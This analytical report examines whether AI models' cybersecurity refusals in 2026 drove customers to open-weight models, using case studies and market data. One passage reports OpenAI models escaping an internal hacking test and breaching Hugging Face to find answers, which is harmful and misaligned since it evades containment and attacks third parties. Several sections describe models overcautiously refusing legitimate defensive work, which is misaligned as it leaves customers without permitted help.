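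Blue also makes almost no difference to the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports the share of advanced security requests that each model completed, including requests to develop chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. A freelance penetration tester therefore gains very little from Blue. The figures don't show how well Blue serves a team that analyses malware, because OpenAI doesn't intend Blue for the kind of work tested here.

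GPT-5.6 Cyber has a better completion rate but costs more. The sample job costs $6.31 on Cyber, compared with $1.90 on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Blue customers get at the usual rate.

Individual applicants must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and live in a region where OpenAI offers the scheme. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity at login. OpenAI does not accept a credential stored on a phone or computer instead. Anyone who removes the key from their account can lose their approval, and would then have to repeat the identity check and review.

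Some individual Blue users lost access because of an error in OpenAI's verification process. In August, OpenAI apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would get their access back. At the time, it allowed no retries or appeals after a failed check, though it now offers some applicants another attempt. OpenAI gives no target for how long applicants will wait. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, puts the wait at several business days for Blue and advises developers to apply before they need access.

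An administrator has to submit an organisation's application, and a large contract does not guarantee approval. Once the application is approved, the looser safeguards apply only after an administrator enables them and the user turns them on for a request. A customer could easily mistake a refusal caused by a wrong setting for a rejection of the work.

OpenAI is more flexible than Anthropic about data retention. Approved customers don't get zero data retention automatically, but they can have it, even for GPT-6 Cyber if they set up an extra form of private safety processing. OpenAI also lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. They can't pass their access on to clients or build it into a product for them, and OpenAI refers companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme.

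### Customers of third-party tools

Many developers use these models through another company's coding tool, such as Cursor, which runs models from several companies. A refusal in Cursor can come from the model's maker, in which case Cursor cannot lift it.

In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Cyber blocks*, a paying customer who develops security software complained that the restrictions blocked most prompts and made Opus 4.8 close to unusable. The developer applied to Anthropic for looser safeguards and named Cursor as the tool. Anthropic told the developer to ask Cursor whether the programme was available there. The developer could find no such option, and Cursor's staff said they were working on it and would offer it to Enterprise teams first.

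By 26 June 2026, Cursor's Enterprise customers could apply to Anthropic for approval for their security teams, according to a copy of Cursor's documentation published by Tech Dev Notes. An administrator had to create a group for the team and submit the application. Approval covered only Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The price was the same as for the ordinary models, but Cursor could no longer promise zero data retention for requests made under the approval. Smaller customers still could not apply through Cursor.

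In the October version of its programme, Anthropic opened Defense Access and Red Team Access to users of third-party platforms. Applicants must first get an enrolment link from the platform, so they can't apply unless it takes part. OpenAI bans passing access on to outside customers, which makes a similar arrangement unlikely under Daybreak's ordinary terms.

Cursor's June documentation also had pages for the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.2, so the customers with the worst access to verification could try one without leaving Cursor.

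### What it costs to stay

A rough formula combines the price of a model with the risk of being blocked:

expected cost of a task = token cost + (chance of a block × hours lost × hourly wage)

With a 30% chance of a block, half an hour lost each time and a wage of $100 an hour, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × $100, or $15 a task. The sample job on Fable 5.1 would then cost $18.25, including $3.25 for tokens. The expected loss exceeds the token cost whenever the chance of a block is above 6.5%.

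The expected loss depends heavily on the chance of a block, which varies greatly with the type of work. At 5%, the ceiling Anthropic gave for all Fable 5 sessions, the expected loss would be $2.50. Security blocks fell by 60% with Fable 5.2. If that cut applied evenly to this customer's work, the chance of a block would fall from 30% to 12% and the expected loss would fall to $6.

The half hour is an assumption, and some blocks take much longer to deal with. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026) describes sessions in which one false positive led to a block on every later message. The affected work included installing firmware and running routine checks on a server. The developer may then have to start a new session and explain the job again. But if Opus 4.8, as a fallback, gave a good answer straight away to four out of five blocked requests,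 the expected loss would fall from $15 to $3.

A weaker model that never blocks requests can still cost the customer more than Fable. Even if its tokens were free, it would save at most $18.25 on the sample job. If each mistake took two hours and $200 to find and fix, the saving would disappear once the weaker model made mistakes on about nine more jobs per hundred than Fable. A serious flaw that reaches customers costs far more. If one cost $10,000, one extra flaw in about 550 jobs would cancel the saving.

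The same arithmetic gives the cost of waiting for approval. Someone who does five such tasks a day would lose about $150 over Defense Access's two-day target and $750 over the ten working days that Red Team Access should take. Wages understate the loss when an intruder is still inside the network, because the damage can grow with every hour of delay.

A second subscription can be cheaper than the wait. If the other provider's model did the blocked work equally well, a $100 ChatGPT Pro plan would pay for itself after seven tasks with an expected loss of $15 each. The developer could also use the plan for other work that month at no extra charge, up to its limits.

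## Developers and companies that turned to another model

Nearly all the customers who have publicly reported switching models after a security refusal switched to a Chinese open-weight model. Switching between the two big American labs would often not have helped, because both labs' models had refused the same work. Few of these customers report cancelling anything, and OpenAI later loosened its safeguards for some of them.

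### An intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. It got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal server clusters over a weekend. The company's security staff used their own AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the intruder had accessed.

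According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyze the attack log with leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran the analysis on the company's own machines with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). They finished in hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company. Under Anthropic's own rules this work was benign, so any block by Fable was probably a false positive.

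Accounts differ on which models refused. Hugging Face's disclosure named none, and Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, mentioned one unnamed model from a leading US company. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a summary of a Reuters story, attributes the refusals to both OpenAI and Anthropic. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) names Claude Opus and Fable and reports that they "largely refused", so some requests may have gone through. TechTarget's account is the best supported because it quotes a later technical post by Hugging Face's engineers, but OpenAI's models may also have refused.

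OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the attackers were several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had escaped from an internal hacking test and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers. By then OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme and was helping the company's staff use its models to improve their defences. Hugging Face thus had help from a closed American model within days of its own disclosure. But OpenAI had unusually good reason to help a company its models had just hacked, so the case is weak evidence of how fast an ordinary customer would get access.

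*Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, described fears that American safeguards could drive customers to Chinese rivals. Asked whether the safeguards hindered security work, OpenAI pointed to a blog post and Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to a teiss article with the same title.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." Part of its reasoning would hold even if hosted models never refused, because a company with stolen credentials in its logs may not want to send them to anyone else.

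### Reviews of a developer's own code

Later that summer, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the online-course company Coursera, and his team asked two coding agents for something more routine, a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent he had just released with Rohit Prsad. Ng (2026) reports in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, did a decent job of mapping possible attacks but then refused to go further, and that Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to hand the work to a less capable model.

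The team instead ran Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in OpenWorker itself and completed the review. Ng says this gave them confidence in the system's security, but he doesn't say how many flaws they found or whether they tried the model that Claude Code offered. We therefore can't tell how well the open models did the review compared with Opus 4.8, the model Fable normally fell back to. Ng also doesn't say that the team stopped using Claude Code or Codex for other work.

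In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code in November 2026 whether a product had any easily fixed security problems. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line change, but the safeguards blocked the fix. Anthropic lets customers fix known flaws in their own code without special access, so this looks like a mistake by the classifier.

The error message directed the developer to the Cyber Verification Program, but the developer objected to the wait, the data retention and the ID check. These terms are a lot to ask for a one-line fix, though they may be reasonable for someone who wants to write exploits. The developer instead used open-weight models hosted in the EU, such as GLM 5.3, to confirm that the problem was real, help fix it and check the result. The developer had hit such blocks before and was furious, but the post doesn't mention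 cancelling a subscription.

### The Bitcoin Red Team

Rob Hamilton runs AnchorWatch, an insurer for people who hold their own bitcoin. Months after he passed an identity check, OpenAI's safeguards stopped him from further analysing a codebase whose problems he had already reported responsibly. "I will be going back to using Chinese open source models", he wrote, as quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns*. Days later OpenAI gave him Daybreak Blue, its lower tier of verified access. He used it to red-team Bitcoin infrastructure (attack it to find weak points) and was blocked again within 19 minutes.

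OpenAI's safeguards probably worked as intended when they blocked Hamilton the second time. He was trying to do red-teaming, which is closer to the advanced work reserved for Daybreak Red than to the work he had been approved for. OpenAI also warns approved customers that its safeguards may still stop a request that looks like offensive security work or is too ambiguous. Hamilton could fairly complain, though, that "trusted access" sounds broader than the access he received.

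From 30 July, thieves exploited a flaw in Coldcard hardware wallets, devices that store the keys to people's bitcoin, and stole well over $100 million. Hamilton and a developer known as Calle then led a volunteer group, the Bitcoin Red Team, that used AI to check the rest of Bitcoin's open-source software. By 8 August the group had scanned 501 projects and produced 7,958 findings, rating 1,280 of them high or critical. It used Kimi K3 for most of the work. It also had limited access to Western models, but most of its spending on computing went to Chinese open-weight ones.

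The total doesn't show that Kimi K3 finds flaws better than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol would have. It is about 16 findings per project, and an unknown number will be false alarms, although maintainers have confirmed many of the serious ones. Price may also have affected the choice of model. The volunteers were scanning hundreds of projects, largely with money from OpenSats, which funds open-source work, so they would have had good reason to look for cheap tokens even without refusals.

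Francis Pouliot, who founded the exchange Bull Bitcoin, said a Chinese open-source model found a way to steal money in a project he was auditing, demonstrated it on a private test network and helped write the patch. He said the American models he pays for then refused to review the patch. This refusal is harder to defend because the Chinese model had already done the risky part, which was finding and proving the flaw.

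These customers still wanted the American models. On 10 August the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, published an open letter in which more than 70 organisations asked the leading labs for trusted access, early use of security-capable models and direct contact with their security teams. The signatories described the open-weight models as less capable, which seems at odds with Bitcoin Magazine's headline.

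### OpenCode under attack

OpenCode is an open-source harness that runs many companies' models. In October 2026 an intruder got into an old system that the company behind OpenCode was retiring, according to FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026). The breach affected 1.4% of the users of OpenCode Console, a cloud service where customers can store their API keys. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the breach might have exposed keys for all three companies' models. One victim found more than $1,700 of unauthorised use in one day.

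On 18 October, Dax Raad, a co-founder of OpenCode, wrote on X that attackers had been trying to get into its systems for 48 hours. The developer Rhys Sullivan asked whether the leading models' security safeguards had got in the way. Raad said they had, partway through the investigation, and called the experience very frustrating. Things improved once OpenAI gave the company Daybreak Blue.

OpenCode and Hamilton had the same tier of access but very different results, most likely because OpenCode was investigating an attack on its own systems, one of the uses OpenAI designed Blue for. OpenCode also seems to have received access during the attack. Vaughan estimated that getting access to Blue would take several business days, so a less prominent company might have had to wait until the worst of the attack was over.

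FintecDaily does not identify the models that refused. If they were OpenAI's, verified access kept a customer who might otherwise have gone to an open model. If they were Claude models, OpenAI won work that Anthropic's safeguards had blocked, and this would be the only case here of a refusal moving security work from one closed provider to another.

### Products designed to change models

Some security companies now assume that any one model will sometimes refuse. TechTarget reported in September 2026 that vendors were building products that can pass a request to another model when the first declines it. The Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 vendors founded in July, has proposed a common design for security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks. The design keeps the customer's security data and rules separate from the AI models, so that a vendor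 can replace a model without rebuilding the rest.

ExtraHop, which sells software for detecting attacks, had agents investigate the exploitation of a known Windows flaw in a lab exercise. Many models refused at first. Most eventually completed a version of the task, but one major model refused every time. Paul Giorgi, the vice-president whose team ran the exercise, concluded that different models refuse at different points.

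A second model helps only when it accepts requests that the first refuses. If two models each refused 20% of a team's requests, only 4% would be refused by both if the refusals were unrelated, but the full 20% would be if the models always refused the same requests. Ng's failed attempts with both Codex and Claude Code suggest that the big closed models' refusals overlap a good deal, which may be why so many customers choose an open-weight model as their alternative.

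Refusals are only one reason to use several models. In tests by Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, no single model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. Two models that each found 40% would together find 64% if their findings overlapped only by chance (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64). A company that wanted to catch more flaws would therefore buy from several providers even if none ever refused.

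In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) of Cisco's threat research group, Talos, uses the title phrase for the friction that arises when safeguards meant for the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse, and either to keep a substitute ready or to use a model that won't refuse in the first place.

Bianco argues that the penalty was once worth accepting because closed models were so far ahead, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap. The fallback system strengthens this argument because Fable 5's usual substitute is Opus 4.8, and Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with that model. If that is right, a customer who switched to GLM-5.2 for the blocked request lost little or no capability and could still use Fable for everything else.

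Few security teams could have switched models as easily as Hugging Face did. Bianco points out that hosting open-weight models is the company's business, and he thinks the switch still delayed its response. In the middle of an attack, a hospital or a small manufacturer would have had to find the machines and expertise to run such a model.

### Customers who stayed, or moved for other reasons

Christopher Lusk, an independent security researcher, filled in Anthropic's form for security users, as the company hopes blocked customers will do. He received an adjustment to his account and has had no trouble with the classifier since. In *Why I Trust Codex More Than Claude Code for Vulnerability Research*, Lusk (2026) credits Anthropic with "offering a path that works" but notes that many other researchers were still hitting blocks in April.

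Lusk moved his vulnerability testing to Codex. In one project, most of the flaws Claude Code reported turned out to be intended behaviour, and he found Codex more careful. He still uses Claude Code every day for design and documentation. Lusk says the classifier isn't why he prefers Codex, though someone who saw only his usage records might well think it was.

Verification doesn't always satisfy customers. In surprisetalk's Hacker News thread *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), a commenter reported that completing OpenAI's identity check in April seemed to have unlocked nothing in the API or Codex. The commenter didn't say which requests failed, so the cause could have been a wrong setting or a task outside the programme.

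OpenCode also moved between closed providers for reasons unrelated to security refusals. Early in 2026 Anthropic stopped outside harnesses from using its Claude subscriptions. Raad then announced that OpenCode would work with OpenAI so that Codex subscribers could use their plans in OpenCode, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. The blog Acidbath reports that OpenCode added support for ChatGPT subscriptions within hours, and that some developers switched to the open-weight GLM-4.7, which was seven times cheaper. Raad said of the dispute that "models aren't sticky", meaning that users can easily leave one for another.

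His remark is true of developers who already work in a harness like OpenCode. Companies that have standardised on one product seem slower to switch. In *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*, Bratton describes Claude Code's dominance as "proving hard to shake", even with rising costs.

### Lost jobs and lost customers

A provider can lose very different amounts of business after a refusal, depending on which of three things the customer does. In a one-off substitution, the customer uses another model for the blocked job and then carries on as before. Multi-homing means using several providers at once and sending each task to whichever will do it. Churn means ending or sharply cutting use of the provider. The table sorts cases by what customers are known to have done, and some could belong in another row if more were known.

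| Customer | What did the security work | Later dealings with the closed labs | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | GLM-5.2 | Joined OpenAI's trusted access programme | One-off substitution |
| Ng's team | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 | Unknown | One-off substitution |
| ./techtipsy's developer | Open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 | Unknown, after repeated blocks | One-off substitution, possibly churn |
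| Hamilton and the Bitcoin Red Team | Mainly Kimi K3 | Hamilton tried Daybreak Blue within days | Multi-homing, with most spending on open models |
| OpenCode | An OpenAI model with Daybreak Blue | Used OpenAI's verified access | Multi-homing |
| ExtraHop | Several models | Still tests and uses several | Multi-homing |
| Lusk | Codex for testing | Kept Claude Code for other work | Multi-homing, for quality |

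No case here clearly documents a lasting switch to another model. The Bitcoin Red Team comes closest because it spent most of its money on Chinese models, but it was a new volunteer project with no long-standing contract with an American company to cancel.

A provider can lose far more revenue from churn, where a customer leaves, than from multi-homing, where a customer uses several providers. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on Claude, a tenth of it on security work, and the safeguards block 30% of that work. Anthropic loses $300 a month if the company sends only the blocked work elsewhere, and $10,000 a month if it leaves altogether, about as much as if 33 such companies moved only their blocked work.

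Multi-homing can still lead to churn later. A company that has opened an account with a second provider, checked its security and taught its staff to use it has already done much of the work of leaving. A price rise or an outage might then lead it to move the remaining $9,700, and nobody would record a refusal as the cause.

### Who tells these stories

People whose work goes through rarely write about it, and neither do most people who accept a fallback answer, so switching looks more common than it is. For example, if eight of ten blocked customers who post about their experience switched, but those who switch are 20 times as likely to post as those who stay, then only about 17% of all blocked customers switched. The factor of 20 is invented, but even with a factor of four, the share would be 50% rather than the 80% seen in the posts.

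Several witnesses also gain from the conclusion that defenders need open or interchangeable models. Hugging Face's business is built around open-source AI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already spoken out against restrictions on open models. Ng finished his review in a harness he had released about a week earlier and was promoting in the same letter. OpenCode benefits when developers want to change models easily, and ExtraHop, Palo Alto Networks and the members of the Agentic SOC Alliance all sell security products. Many in the Bitcoin industry were asking for better access to American models, and stories about having to rely on China strengthened that request, though the Bitcoin companies had no obvious stake in Chinese AI.

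Because of these interests, the witnesses' general conclusions deserve more doubt than their accounts of what happened. OpenAI had little reason to publicise a Chinese model's success, yet it confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open-source models when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face's remark in defence of safeguards also went against its commercial interest. The ./techtipsy developer has no product to sell in this dispute, but someone who runs a blog from a home server may be more willing than most to leave a big provider.

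There are fewer cases than articles. Several outlets ran Reuters's story on Hugging Face, and Ng, Bianco, TechTarget and FintecDaily all cite the same incident. One of the Bitcoin witnesses, a developer called PortlandHODL, contrasted an agreeable American model with a Chinese one that found 78 critical vulnerabilities. PortlandHODL does work for Hamilton's company.

Most of the refusals date from July and August 2026, before Anthropic cut its security blocks, so its customers might have less reason to complain now. The cases from October and November show only that some legitimate work still triggered safeguards.

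Other switches never become public. A bank that moves its malware analysis to a model on its own servers has no reason to announce it, and a company under attack has good reasons to keep quiet. More customers have therefore almost certainly switched than the published cases show, though they may still be a small share of those who have had a request blocked.

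## What usage and spending data show

Market data from 2026 show no sign that security refusals drove many customers away from Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies gained business customers between June and October, and nearly all the American businesses that paid for access to open models in June also paid at least one of the two. However, most of these data would not show when a customer stays with Anthropic and sends only the blocked work elsewhere, as several customers in the published cases did.

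### Spending by American businesses

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, publishes a monthly index of what its American business customers spend on AI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 42.4% of them paid Anthropic and 39.5% paid OpenAI in June 2026. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), puts the October figures at 44.8% and 40.6%. Anthropic, whose Fable model features in many of the complaints from that summer, gained more customers than OpenAI.

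Ramp uses the number of businesses that pay for model-serving platforms as a rough proxy for the number of open-weight model users. These platforms offer open and closed models from many companies through one account. Their customers made up 4.5% of businesses spending on AI in January and 5.8% in June. By August the share was 6.4%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

Few of the platforms' customers had left the American labs, and they seem to have added open models to what they already bought. In June, 93.2% of them also paid Anthropic, 85.8% paid OpenAI, and 96.4% paid at least one of the two. The other 3.6% are about one in 500 of all businesses that spend on AI. The platforms' customers also spent heavily, with a median of $248 per employee that month, compared with $10.59 for AI-spending businesses in general.

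The index has large limitations. A business with a single cheap subscription counts the same as one that spends millions, so a customer could move nine-tenths of its work elsewhere and still count as an Anthropic customer. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. If a few of those businesses cut their use, the labs could lose a lot of money with hardly any change in the index. The index also leaves out individuals and foreign companies. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, doesn't pay a platform, so it doesn't count as a user of one. Expense records also don't show why a business bought something.

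In Ramp's data, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in the month after its return, and 11.4% of the money they spent there. GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* attributes Fable's low share to its price, which was about twice Sol's. Fallbacks to Opus would also have lowered Fable's share a little, because the tokens they use count as Opus tokens. If safeguards had diverted 5% of Fable's tokens, its share would otherwise have been about 6.3%. Refusals could have had a larger effect by discouraging companies from choosing Fable at all, but Ramp's records can't separate that from the effect of price.

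Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts spending on the labs' own coding agents at $24 billion, up from $1 billion a year earlier. Open-source models' share of usage rose from 11% to 19%, but they accounted for only 4% of spending. If both percentages cover the same market, open models brought in less than a fifth as much money as closed models for the same amount of use. A shift of work to open models therefore shows up far more clearly in usage data than in the revenue of the companies that serve them. Menlo, a venture capital firm, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, the largest source of public data on open-model use, so it gains if either looks successful.

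### Token counts on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models and publishes weekly counts of the tokens each one handles. Chinese open-weight labs had almost no share of this traffic in spring 2025. By mid-April 2026 they accounted for more than half of the tokens handled by the nine largest vendors' models, according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026).

That rise came before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, so Fable 5 could not have caused it. Earlier models also refused some security work, so refusals may have contributed a little, but security is a small part of what developers do. Price explains a change this large much better. Codesota notes that some vendors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others', so a low price attracts heavy use and also makes a model look bigger when usage is measured in tokens rather than dollars.

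OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that the platform handles only 1–2% of the world's language-model tokens and attracts people who favour open models. Developers who use Claude Code or Codex through an ordinary subscription don't appear in OpenRouter's counts. In July, AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, had risen quickly in OpenRouter's charts since its June launch. A new, cheap and capable model would probably have risen quickly even if no American model had refused anything.

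### Surveys of developers

The largest survey of coding agents in 2026, reported in JetBrains Research's *AI Coding Agents* (2026), covered more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. About 39% used Claude Code at work, up from 18% in January. GitHub Copilot was second at 21%, down from 29% a year earlier. Since January, Codex had risen from 3% to 16%, while Cursor had fallen from 18% to 12%. The open-source harness OpenCode had 7%.

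The survey's shares for individual tools add up to more than 100%, which suggests that many developers use several agents. Claude Code was the main tool for 31% of developers, so about a fifth of its users relied more on another tool. Those users already have another agent available when Claude Code refuses a request.

JetBrains sells programming software, including AI tools, but it weights the answers by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its products. A bigger problem for studying refusals is that its list of job roles includes developers, data scientists, testers and infrastructure engineers, but not penetration testers, malware analysts or incident responders. The people most likely to have security work blocked are therefore largely missing, unless they also described themselves as developers. The published results don't mention refusals either.

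Other surveys add little about switching. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams' work, asked 636 engineering professionals and also got 39% for Claude Code, with 20% for Codex, according to IT Brew's *The most popular AI coding tools right now*. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 37% of respondents used agents at work every day in April, up from 14% in 2025, but it didn't measure whether they had changed provider. Stack Overflow's regular visitors are more likely to see its surveys, as Our World in Data points out, so the results may not represent developers in general.

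The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, asked a more relevant question: which AI tools had people kept using, and which had they dropped? Someone who dropped a tool over refusals could have said so. But the newsletter planned to publish its first results in February or March 2026, months before Fable 5 existed.

### Codex's rise and Claude Code's slow July

Codex grew much faster than Claude Code in the summer of 2026, while complaints about Fable's safeguards were spreading. Codex reached 20 million weekly users in August, according to 凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The article also cites estimates from TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm, that Claude Code's annualized revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June. Revenue then barely grew for four weeks, from $14.26 billion on 6 July to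 $14.5 billion on 3 August, before reaching $15.12 billion a week later.

Other explanations fit the slowdown at least as well as the safeguards do. The article's explanation is that Claude Code was running out of developers to win over. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Anthropic's growth slowed over the whole third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), even though the company reduced its security blocks in September.

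Codex's user numbers are also a poor measure of developers leaving Claude. OpenAI's July and August figures appear to combine Codex with ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. Even in June, about a fifth of Codex users were not developers, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026). Many of the developers may have kept using Claude Code or never used it.

Refusals could have only a small effect on Claude Code's revenue. If security work brings in 10% of that revenue, safeguards block 30% of that work, and 17% of the affected customers send the blocked work elsewhere, Anthropic would lose about 0.5% of Claude Code's revenue, or $77 million a year. TickerTrends's estimate fell by $120 million in the last full week of July and recovered a week later. If every affected customer moved the blocked work, the loss would be 3%, or about $450 million a year, which is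 still less than Claude Code's growth in the four weeks to 10 August. All three percentages are assumptions, but the calculation shows that hundreds of companies could behave like those in the published cases without visibly changing these totals.

### Other reasons for moving

Companies that choose open models mostly cite cost and control. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) lists lower prices, the freedom to retrain the model, and more assurance that a supplier won't train a competing product on the customer's data. Thomson Reuters built its own model on Alibaba's open Qwen to take over document review that had run on Claude, so Anthropic lost that work for reasons unrelated to security. Harvey, a legal technology company backed by OpenAI, built a model on Kimi K3 and said it did better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

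Businesses also move work between closed models to save money. Some told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the company-wide default because these were good enough. In August, monthly AI spending per employee among the top 1% of firms fell by 9.7%. Ramp pointed to summer holidays and falling prices, and said open and Chinese models did not seem to be the cause.

Earlier in the year, Kharazian had warned of threats to Anthropic's lead. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI, summarised the warning. Anthropic earned more when customers used more tokens, even where a cheaper option would do, and Uber had already spent its 2026 AI budget on Claude. Anthropic's service had also got worse because the company was short of computing power. The summary doesn't mention refusals, but it appeared before Fable's launch.

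Usage limits matter most to people on subscriptions. In July OpenAI temporarily dropped its five-hour limit on Codex. Within hours of OpenAI announcing that it had passed 7 million weekly users, Anthropic extended its promotional terms for Fable and kept Claude Code's weekly limits 50% higher, according to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Days later Anthropic made Fable, its best model, a permanent part of its more expensive plans. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had made Anthropic's original plan to charge separately for Fable untenable. Anthropic clearly made these changes because it was worried about losing subscribers.

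Rate limits can be enough to make a developer switch coding agents. In *Coding agents have no moat*, Bedor describes moving most work from Claude Code to Codex after repeatedly hitting Claude Code's limits. Bedor lost a few conveniences, such as starting a coding session from a phone, but had to change little else, because the code and data belong to the user and plain English instructions work with any agent. Several other things had annoyed Anthropic's customers, including a test that denied Claude Code to some new subscribers, but Bedor says none of them prompted the move.

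When switching is this easy, a minor irritation can be enough to prompt it. The developer in the earlier example loses an average of $15 to blocks on each security task. If setting up a second agent takes half an hour, worth $50, switching pays for itself after four such tasks. A large company might spend $10,000 on contracts, security checks and training, and would need about 670 tasks to recover it. Freelancers and small firms are therefore likely to switch over refusals much sooner than large companies, which provide most of the labs' revenue.

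Because switching agents is easy, it is also harder to tell why customers leave. A customer annoyed by blocks may name only the last irritation, such as a rate limit. A developer already tempted by a cheaper model may leave after one infuriating refusal and blame the refusal alone.

### The weeks without Fable 5

The US government accidentally created something like an experiment when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, according to the company statement quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The suspension began on 12 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

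Ramp's figures show no surge in businesses paying OpenAI. The share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1. But Ramp counted a business as an Anthropic customer for the month if it paid for anything, including a subscription that renewed before the suspension. Companies may have used OpenAI's models more during those weeks without any change in these shares.

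There is no sign of a rush in Codex's user numbers either. OpenAI reported 5 million weekly users on 3 June, up from about 600,000 at the start of the year. At the same percentage growth rate, Codex would have had more than 8 million by 9 July, when GPT-5.6 came out, but it passed 6 million only around or after that date. 董 gives conflicting dates for the July milestones. Whichever dates are right, Codex grew more slowly during the suspension than before it, and the jump to 8 million, which took only days, came after the new model's release.

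Even a clear move to Codex in June would have been weak evidence about the effect of refusals. The suspension took Fable away for every task, so it affected a developer building a shopping site as much as one analysing malware, whereas a security block stops only particular requests. Fable also refused no requests while it was switched off. Customers knew that the government had ordered the suspension, so they had less reason to resent Anthropic's own rules.

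That customers stayed when they lost Fable completely is weak evidence that they would tolerate losing it for a few tasks. Fable had been on sale for less than two weeks when it disappeared, so few companies can have come to depend on it, and they could go back to the Claude models they had used in May. Those models also had security safeguards. Their situation was different from that of a company that has built its security work around one model and then sees that work blocked month after month.

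### A test that could separate the causes

A better test would compare security-heavy projects with other projects before and after a dated change in safeguards. A price cut, an outage or a new rival model should affect both groups, while a change in security blocks should mainly affect the first. The calculation is simple:

effect of the safeguards = change in Claude's share of work in security-heavy projects − change in its share in other projects

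Suppose that after Anthropic loosened its safeguards, Claude's share rose from 30% to 36% in security-heavy projects and from 40% to 42% in other projects. The two-point rise in the other projects would reflect general causes, such as a better model. Subtracting it from the six-point rise in security-heavy projects would leave four points as the estimated effect of loosening the safeguards.

Anthropic's changes in late 2026 provide several dates to test:

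| Date in 2026 | Change | Expected effect on Claude's share of security-heavy work, relative to other work |
|---|---|---|
| August | Narrower biology classifier | None |
| September | Fable 5.1, with fewer security blocks | Rise |
| 6 October | Wider verified access | Rise, mainly among approved customers |
| November | Fable 5.2, with fewer security blocks again | Rise |

The August change is a useful check because it should not have affected which agent security-heavy projects chose. If those projects moved towards Claude then too, something other than security safeguards was probably responsible. Fable's return on 1 July with a stricter classifier is a worse date to test, because customers had no access to Fable just before then and GPT-5.6 arrived eight days later.

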